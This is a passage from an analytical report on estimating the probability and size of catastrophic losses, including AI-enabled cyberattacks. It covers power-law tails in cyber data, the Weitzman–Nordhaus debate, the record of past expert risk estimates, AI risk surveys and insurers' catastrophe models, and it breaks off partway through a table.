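Here *m* is the smallest loss that fits the pattern, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss ten times as large is 10^a times as rare, so a low exponent means a heavy tail.

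Suppose that one event a year costs more than $1 billion. This is close to the historical rate, since Johansmeyer lists 24 cyber events of at least $800 million in 27 years. The average time between larger events then depends entirely on the exponent:

| Exponent *a* | Over $10 billion | Over $100 billion | Over $1 trillion | Chance of no $100 billion event in 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 years | 1,000 years | 32,000 years | 97% |
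| 1 | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 76% |
| 0.7 | 5 years | 25 years | 126 years | 34% |

Three analysts using different exponents could agree on how many events exceed $1 billion and still differ by a factor of 40 on how many exceed $100 billion. The absence of a $100 billion event in 27 years doesn't show which exponent is right, because it would be unsurprising with any of them.

### Why the average can be infinite

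When the exponent *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is m × a ÷ (a − 1). If *m* is $1 billion, the average is $3 billion when *a* is 1.5 and $11 billion when *a* is 1.1. The average is infinite when *a* is 1 or less.

We can see why by sorting losses into bands of $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on. With an exponent of 1, the losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the previous band and ten times as rare. Each band therefore adds the same amount to the average, about $2.3 billion, and there is no largest band. With an exponent of 0.7, losses ten times as large are only five times as rare, so each band adds twice as much as the one before.

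*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) argues that models with an infinite average loss often fit real losses better than the alternatives, while accepting that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money. With such models, the average of past losses may never settle down, because an occasional record loss pulls it up again.

An analyst can make the average finite by capping losses. The next table is still based on the assumption of one event a year above $1 billion, and any loss above the cap is counted as equal to the cap.

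| Exponent *a* | Expected yearly loss, cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $10 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 1 | $7.9 billion | $10.2 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 0.7 | $24 billion | $51 billion | $103 billion |

With an exponent of 1.5, the cap hardly affects the expected loss. But with an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles it, so a figure such as "$51 billion a year" depends heavily on the cap chosen.

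World output, a little over $100 trillion a year, is a rough upper limit on the production that could be lost in a year. The limit for a cyberattack is probably much lower and depends on how many computers share a weakness, how long repairs take and how people react. As news of NotPetya spread, for example, companies it had not reached switched off their computers to avoid infection (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*).

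Estimating the maximum size of a loss from past data is risky. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches that each exposed more than 50,000 personal records between 2007 and April 2015. They found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size, which they put at about 200 million records and expected to grow by half within five years. But in 2017 Yahoo said a 2013 breach had affected all three billion of its accounts, 15 times the estimated maximum. The breach happened during the period they studied, but Yahoo had not yet disclosed it.

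### Exponents found in cyber data

Most studies of cyber losses and data breaches find exponents below 1. The most recent, by Henderson and colleagues, uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used an AI model to identify claims that belonged to a shared event, and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. The full economic loss can't be determined from claims, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

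The paper itself gives the exponent as 1.74. Researchers write power laws in two ways: the exponent for the probability of a loss of exactly a given size is one higher than the exponent for the probability of a larger loss. One of the paper's equations uses 1.74 where 0.74 belongs, although the result printed beside it is correct. A reader who confused the two exponents would think that an event ten times as large was 55 times as rare, and that the average loss was finite.

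Henderson and colleagues then extrapolate from the largest event in their data, a 2023 attack through the file-transfer software MOVEit. They expect an event of that size about every four years and one 100 times as large every 206 years on average. They count MOVEit as a $2 billion loss, so the larger event would cost $200 billion. This is the closest thing to a statistical forecast of a cyberattack that would just meet OpenAI's threshold, but it has several weaknesses.

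The 206-year figure is the average return period from 10,000 power laws fitted to resampled versions of the data. The return periods varied so much that their standard deviation was 621 years, and a few very long ones can greatly raise the average. For example, if two equally plausible fits give 20 years and 400 years, the average return period is 210 years, but the average yearly chance is 2.6%, equivalent to once in 38 years. Applying the best-fitting exponent directly to the MOVEit rate gives a return period of about 130 years.

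The number of victims is also an imperfect measure of losses in dollars. CrowdStrike was the costliest event of the period, at $1.7 billion, but ranked only third by number of victims. If ten times as many victims meant only five times the loss, an exponent of 0.74 for victims would become about 1.06 for dollars, and the average loss would be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger.

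The data fit a log-normal distribution about equally well, meaning that the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Very large losses are rarer under this distribution than under a power law, and the average loss is always finite. The researchers chose the power law because they wanted a worst case.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) measured losses in dollars, which avoids the problem of conversion. Of its 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, only 3,792, about one in 35, had a known loss and enough information about the company. Malicious data breaches cost $25 million on average, with a median of about $0.5 million. For most types of event, the exponent was below 0.5.

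An exponent that low probably doesn't hold for the largest events. With an exponent of 0.5, if one event a year exceeded $1 billion, one would exceed $100 billion every ten years on average, and the chance of seeing none that large in 27 years would be only 7%. The tail may get thinner at the top, or the few losses that become public may be unrepresentative.

Studies of stolen records disagree about whether the tail is changing. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a stable exponent of 0.7 in 956 breaches. Wheatley and colleagues, including Maillart and Sornette, later used more data and found that the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They had to leave out more than a third of the breaches in their databases because nobody had reported the size. According to *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026), breaches of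 undisclosed size rose from about 300 a year in 2008–2011 to 1,109 in 2017. If the missing breaches differ from the others, the apparent trend could partly reflect changes in disclosure.

| Study | Data | Measure of size | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 events with several victims, 2020–2024 | Victims | 0.74 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 events, 2008–2020 | Dollars | Mostly below 0.5 |
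| Earlier studies cited by Chen and Wang | Cyber losses | Dollars | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 619 large breaches, 2007–2015 | Records | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, 2000–2008 | Records | 0.7, plus or minus 0.1 |

*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) instead uses a bell curve to model an insurer's total loss when a cloud service fails. It assumes that each customer's loss is moderate and that the danger is many customers losing service at once. The paper says the approximation may fail if single losses have heavy tails.

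All the data in the table end by 2024, so extrapolating from them assumes that newer AI models change neither the rate of events nor the exponent.

### How few events fix the exponent

Analysts estimate the exponent from the largest losses, because a power law usually describes only the tail. Chen and Wang give the top 1% to 5% of the data as a rough guide. That is 38 to 190 of the 3,792 losses that Malavasi and colleagues used, and five or six at most of their 110 cases of cyber extortion.

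Records of the very largest events are shorter still. Johansmeyer lists ten since 2005, or about one every two years, and Henderson and colleagues count three that cost over $10 billion. If three in ten events above $1 billion also pass $10 billion, the exponent is about 0.5. If three in ten of those also pass $100 billion, then 9% of all the events do, or about one every 22 years. But if two of the three estimates were too high and only one event passed $10 billion, the exponent would be 1 and a $100 billion event would come once in 200 years, about nine times less often. Henderson and colleagues use smaller events because they consider the six catastrophes of the past decade too few to fit any curve.

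Even if every cost estimate were perfect, the exponent would be uncertain because there are so few events. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 24 events and an estimate of 1, the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4. In the example with one event a year above $1 billion, this means a $100 billion event could come anywhere from once in 16 years to once in 630 years. Narrowing the range to 0.9 to 1.1 would take nearly 400 events, which at one a year is nearly four centuries of data.

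### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about the tail can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if the underlying risk follows a bell curve rather than a power law.

Suppose an analyst knows that outcomes follow a bell curve but not how wide the curve is. She has to average over narrow and wide curves, and the wide ones account for nearly all the extreme outcomes. The averaged curve has a power-law tail, although none of the individual bell curves does. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it, because disasters are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency from experience.

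Weitzman combined this with the idea that a loss hurts more when people have less. Under one common assumption, the harm from a fall in consumption is roughly proportional to 1 divided by what remains. Take three possible disasters:

| Chance | Consumption that remains | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/10 | about 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1/1,000 | about 1 |
| 0.01% | 1/100,000 | about 10 |

Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before and adds ten times as much to the expected harm. If the list continues, the total expected harm has no limit. Weitzman calculated a related quantity, the amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, which grows without limit in a similar way.

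To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to a larger version of the value of a statistical life. This larger value is roughly what people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilization. If it is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, 0.1%. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount people should give up rises without limit as this value rises, however much data they have. The result can therefore depend on a value that nobody knows.

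The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- the spread of outcomes is uncertain, and what the analyst believes beforehand does not make very wide spreads vanishingly unlikely;
- no prior knowledge puts a firm limit on losses;
- people remain averse to risk even when they have almost nothing.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions don't hold for a wide range of risks. He developed the argument in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

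Nordhaus objected to the assumption that harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also pointed out that the theorem does not model policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best.

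Nordhaus then looked for tails heavy enough for the theorem to hold. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods. The exponents were between 3.7 and 4.5 for falls of more than about 15%, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike risk, were at least 4, compared with the usual value of about 2.

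His margin is smaller than this suggests, because he wrote the exponent one way in his condition and another in his estimates. Once they match, the coefficient required for Weitzman's measure falls by one, and for the worst collapses it is about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is too close to 2 to be reassuring. The collapses were also national, so other countries could still trade and send aid, unlike in a worldwide catastrophe.

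Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argued that replacing infinity with a cap leaves a very large number that depends on where the cap is set, so the practical problem remains. He added that the theorem doesn't affect the great majority of cost-benefit analyses, because they concern risks with limited losses.

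The two economists disagree mainly about whether evidence can set a limit on how extreme an outcome could be, and less about the mathematics. For climate change, Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. There is no comparable record for AI. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case where the theorem applied, but he listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify continued attention to extreme events.

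### Using an estimate with no agreed limit

Weitzman's theorem matters little for a single loss of $200 billion, which is less than 0.2% of a year's world output. People would be only slightly poorer on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. The theorem matters much more for extinction or the collapse of civilization, where there is no agreed limit on the harm. For those risks, his argument implies that analysts should show how the expected loss changes with different caps on the harm and different assumptions about the probability of extreme losses, rather than present a single figure as if the data had produced it.

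Nordhaus suggests a test for whether the missing limit matters to a decision. For example, a building code might keep houses 100 meters from an earthquake fault because of the 100-year earthquake. Officials can repeat the analysis for the 1,000-year earthquake, then the 10,000-year one. If the best distance stops changing, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, the most extreme events determine the answer and there is no best policy.

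The same test works for the capped losses calculated earlier. Suppose that safeguards costing $5 billion a year would halve the number of attacks of every size. With an exponent of 1.5, they would save about $1.5 billion a year, less than they cost, under all three caps. With an exponent of 0.7, they would save between $12 billion and $52 billion, more than they cost under any of the caps. With an exponent of 1, they would save between $4 billion and just over $6 billion, so whether they are worth the cost would depend on the cap. For this decision, better evidence about the exponent would help more than agreement on the largest possible loss.

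## Judging expert estimates made without a track record

When records of past losses can't show how often a catastrophe will happen, governments and researchers often ask experts to estimate the probability. Most of these estimates about AI will take decades to check. But experts made similar ones for nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and the year 2000 computer problem, and we now know what happened.

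### Nuclear reactors

In 1957 American officials had almost no experience with commercial reactors, so they polled experts. The experts put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, about $80 billion in today's prices. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

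The next estimate, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), came from a calculation. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen diagrammed how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the results. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 American reactors expected by 1980. They thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

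American reactors of this kind had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule for empty records, that rules out only rates above 3 ÷ 200, or one melt every 67 reactor-years. The estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, and only the model supported the difference.

Three years later, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study's team had badly handled common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems that engineers had assumed would fail separately. The reviewers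 also found that the executive summary, the part most people read, played down the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the findings.

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That is the only core melt at a large American power reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts over that period is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. The American record is therefore compatible with the estimate, though a single event can't confirm it.

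Five large power reactors worldwide, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, have had severe core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, the top of the range the study gave. This is not a fair test of the study, which covered only American designs. But the three Fukushima reactors melted because one tsunami cut off their power and cooling, the kind of common-cause failure Lewis and colleagues had warned about.

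The 1957 poll was less accurate. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity, and two such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is 100 times the rate the experts estimated. If we exclude Chernobyl, which lacked the containment building of an American plant, the rate is still 50 times their estimate.

The 1975 study was most useful for finding weak points. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators had not changed their priorities to reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. SaferAI similarly thinks its cyberattack models are better for comparing stages of an attack than for predicting total losses.

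### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

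NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By the end of the program in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

| Estimate per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About one in a million |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

The engineers' figure was close to what one would expect from older rockets. About 1 in 25 of the nearly 2,900 earlier launches that Feynman cited had failed. Managers argued that NASA took more care with a crewed spacecraft. That might justify a lower figure, but hardly one 4,000 times lower. The Shuttle's 24 flights without a loss didn't support the managers' figure either, since that record only rules out loss rates above 1 in 8.

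Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later reanalyzed the program using what it had learned and put the risk on those flights at around 1 in 10.

### The year 2000 problem

Fears can also turn out to be exaggerated. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s some experts predicted failures in banking, electricity and air traffic control, and a few expected a recession. The research firm Gartner estimated that companies and governments spent $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. When the date came, little went wrong. The United States briefly lost some data from its spy satellites, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

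Prevention explains part of this, because programmers who tested their systems with the new date found real faults and fixed them. But Italy, Russia and other countries that started late or spent little also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, though nobody can say how much. The comparison is imperfect, because some of those countries depended less on computers, and many used foreign software that its makers had already repaired. Most likely, repairs prevented many separate faults, and the predicted collapse of whole systems was never very probable.

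The same problem will affect warnings about AI. If a warning leads to precautions and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked. Forecasters can help by giving one probability with precautions and another without them, as the biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study did. But only one of those situations will occur, so nobody will be able to check both forecasts.

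### When the argument may be wrong

The Shuttle managers' estimate was only as good as their reasoning, and the chance that their reasoning was wrong was far higher than 1 in 100,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

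The vertical bar means "given that". A report that gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has estimated only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001

The chance of disaster is now about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

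A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading ones do. They also discuss the safety case for a particle collider in New York State, which put the risk of destroying the Earth with an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times that limit.

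That safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Two researchers published the problem after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real.

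The formula applies to damage estimates too. Suppose a model gives a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion cyberattack, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the yearly probability in that case is 1%, the combined probability rises to about 0.05% and the expected loss to about $102 million a year.

The weak part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider experiments "we really have very little idea" what it is. The method also matters mainly for tiny probabilities, because correcting them can hardly move them any way but upward. If experts put a risk at 50%, the possibility that they are wrong could move it in either direction.

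An expert estimate made without a track record is more credible when several independent arguments support it. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would be too electrically charged to be dangerous, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that such black holes grow too slowly to matter. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed.

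### A 62% chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall probability of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

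A headline could turn this into "experts expect AI to cause $100 billion in damage", but the word "or" makes that a misreading. The probability of either outcome is:

P(deaths or dollars) = P(deaths) + P(dollars) − P(both)

Suppose two experts expect any event that causes $100 billion in damage to kill at least 50 people. One gives 62% to an event with 50 deaths and 1% to an event with $100 billion in damage, while the other gives 62% to both. Both would answer 62% in the survey, so that answer shows only that an expert's probability for the $100 billion event is no higher than 62%.

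The death threshold probably accounts for most of the 62%, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than $100 billion in damage. At $13 million each, 50 deaths come to $650 million, less than 1% of $100 billion. One airliner crash would be enough. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Few people would call that software AI, but a similar failure in an AI system would meet the threshold. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer.

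The institute also asked about much larger catastrophes, in which more than 10% of the world's population, over 800 million people, dies within five years because of AI. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
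|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

Each of these estimates assumes a particular rate of progress, so anyone who wants an overall probability of catastrophe also has to estimate how likely each rate is. Comparing the rows is more informative, since it shows that the experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe this century about five times as likely.

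Medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the panel, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### MIT's five levels of harm

The research group MIT FutureTech got more alarming estimates when it surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, in three rounds, in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took new precautions, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10%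 and all 24 stayed above 5%.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech defined the levels for ten types of harm, including these two:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
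| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion does not fit any level. That gap would include most of the losses that matter in the debate over thresholds, from just above the usual damage estimate for NotPetya to just below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe one. "Catastrophic" also covers a total surveillance state, a worldwide breakdown of trust and the global collapse of democracy. So the 21.5%, like the Forecasting Research Institute's 62%, is not a forecast of $100 billion in losses.

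Dividing the damage threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per death for MIT's definition of catastrophe and $2 billion per death for the institute's definition of a major event, which is 20,000 times as much. The damage threshold is therefore easier to reach than the death threshold in MIT's survey, while the reverse is true in the institute's.

The results are also hard to reconcile. The institute's experts implied a chance of about 16% that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. MIT's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, even though their definition requires 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. MIT also counted harms that the institute did not, such as the collapse of democracy, which could explain some of the difference.

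MIT's method could also have inflated its estimates. MIT reports averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8% but the median is 2%. An expert with no idea who spread the 100 points evenly across the five outcomes would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest result in the survey. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of catastrophe from each would imply an 85% chance of at least one within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but MIT's figures don't show by how much.

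### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for these forecasts.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened, and they think substitutes such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will lose control of AI. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but there is no such theory of how technology and governments will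 develop. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as high as 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

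Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's ordinary record, even a good one, whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

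Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree only about rare events, which make up one in a hundred of the questions. A test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be good evidence that her estimates were too high. Such a test could show that she generally exaggerates, but not whether she was wrong about AI in particular.

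Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. This is plausible but hard to measure, and people whose jobs depend on selling AI may have the opposite bias.

Their argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for $100 billion in damage, because analysts can extrapolate roughly from the long record of smaller losses from cyberattacks and blackouts.

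### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

There is little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old forecasts in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found few. Most of the forecasts were too vague to check or gave no probabilities. For example, one from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

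*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Scores are the average squared error, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

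| Topic | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists and non-specialists both beat a simple rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though that rule used rates nobody could have known in advance. Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and accuracy fell for forecasts further into the future.

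So some long-range forecasts are better than guesswork. But Tetlock and colleagues chose to ask about things that change slowly, and AI changes quickly. Their samples were also small, with only four specialists in 1988 and 11 on nuclear weapons in 1997. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

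Forecasts about AI have a worse record, and the errors are mostly underestimates of its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. On four tests of AI's abilities, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

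Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its harm, because they may also have underestimated defenders. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that have come due was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so it gives no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

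*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show who is good at predicting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support such forecasts. The tournament's results so far are a reason to keep expectations modest, because people who are right about next year's models may not be much better than others at estimating the chance of a disaster in 2050.

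### Acting without a reliable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments relying on probabilities that nobody can justify, and have no objection in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) missed this point when it accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence arrives.

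Governments can't avoid judging how likely such damage is, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger disaster, argues that officials often have to use rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better. Without numbers, they would be left with words such as "negligible", which imply a probability without stating one. In geopolitics, where forecasters can check their results, *Value of Precision* found that numerical probabilities are more informative than verbal ones. That supports using numbers where people have shown some skill at forecasting, but a made-up number is no more informative than a vague word.

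Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restricting AI development. One reader replied that the risk is uncertain, so policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it. Their answer is a political principle rather than a finding about risk, and it offers little guidance on cheap precautions that restrict hardly anyone.

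For a decision about a particular precaution, officials can work out how likely the disaster would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and would halve the chance of a $200 billion attack:

$500 million ÷ ($200 billion × 50%) = 0.5% a year

Disagreement among experts affects the decision about the safeguard only when their estimates of the yearly chance fall on opposite sides of 0.5%. Experts who estimate 2% and 20% should both support the safeguard, while those who estimate 0.1% and 0.001% should both oppose it if avoiding the loss is its only benefit.

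## How insurers estimate catastrophic losses

An insurer that covers houses in Florida has to set this year's premiums without knowing whether the coming hurricane season will be the worst in a century, and it needs enough money to pay the claims if it is. To plan for this, insurers use catastrophe models, software that simulates many possible disasters to estimate how often losses of each size occur. They have extended the method from storms to terrorism and cyberattacks, and some researchers want to extend it to AI.

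### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model starts with a long list of simulated events, each with a yearly probability. For each one, it calculates which insured property the event would hit, how much damage that property would suffer, and how much insurers would owe under their policies. It then sorts the events by the size of the insured loss.

Take an invented insurer that covers 10,000 houses on one coast, each worth $300,000. Owners pay the first $10,000 of any damage, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit of $125,000 per house. Suppose only three storms are possible:

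| Storm | Chance each year | Houses hit | Damage per house | Total damage | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4% | 5,000 | $15,000 | $75 million | $25 million |
| Severe | 1% | 8,000 | $60,000 | $480 million | $400 million |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 10,000 | $150,000 | $1.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

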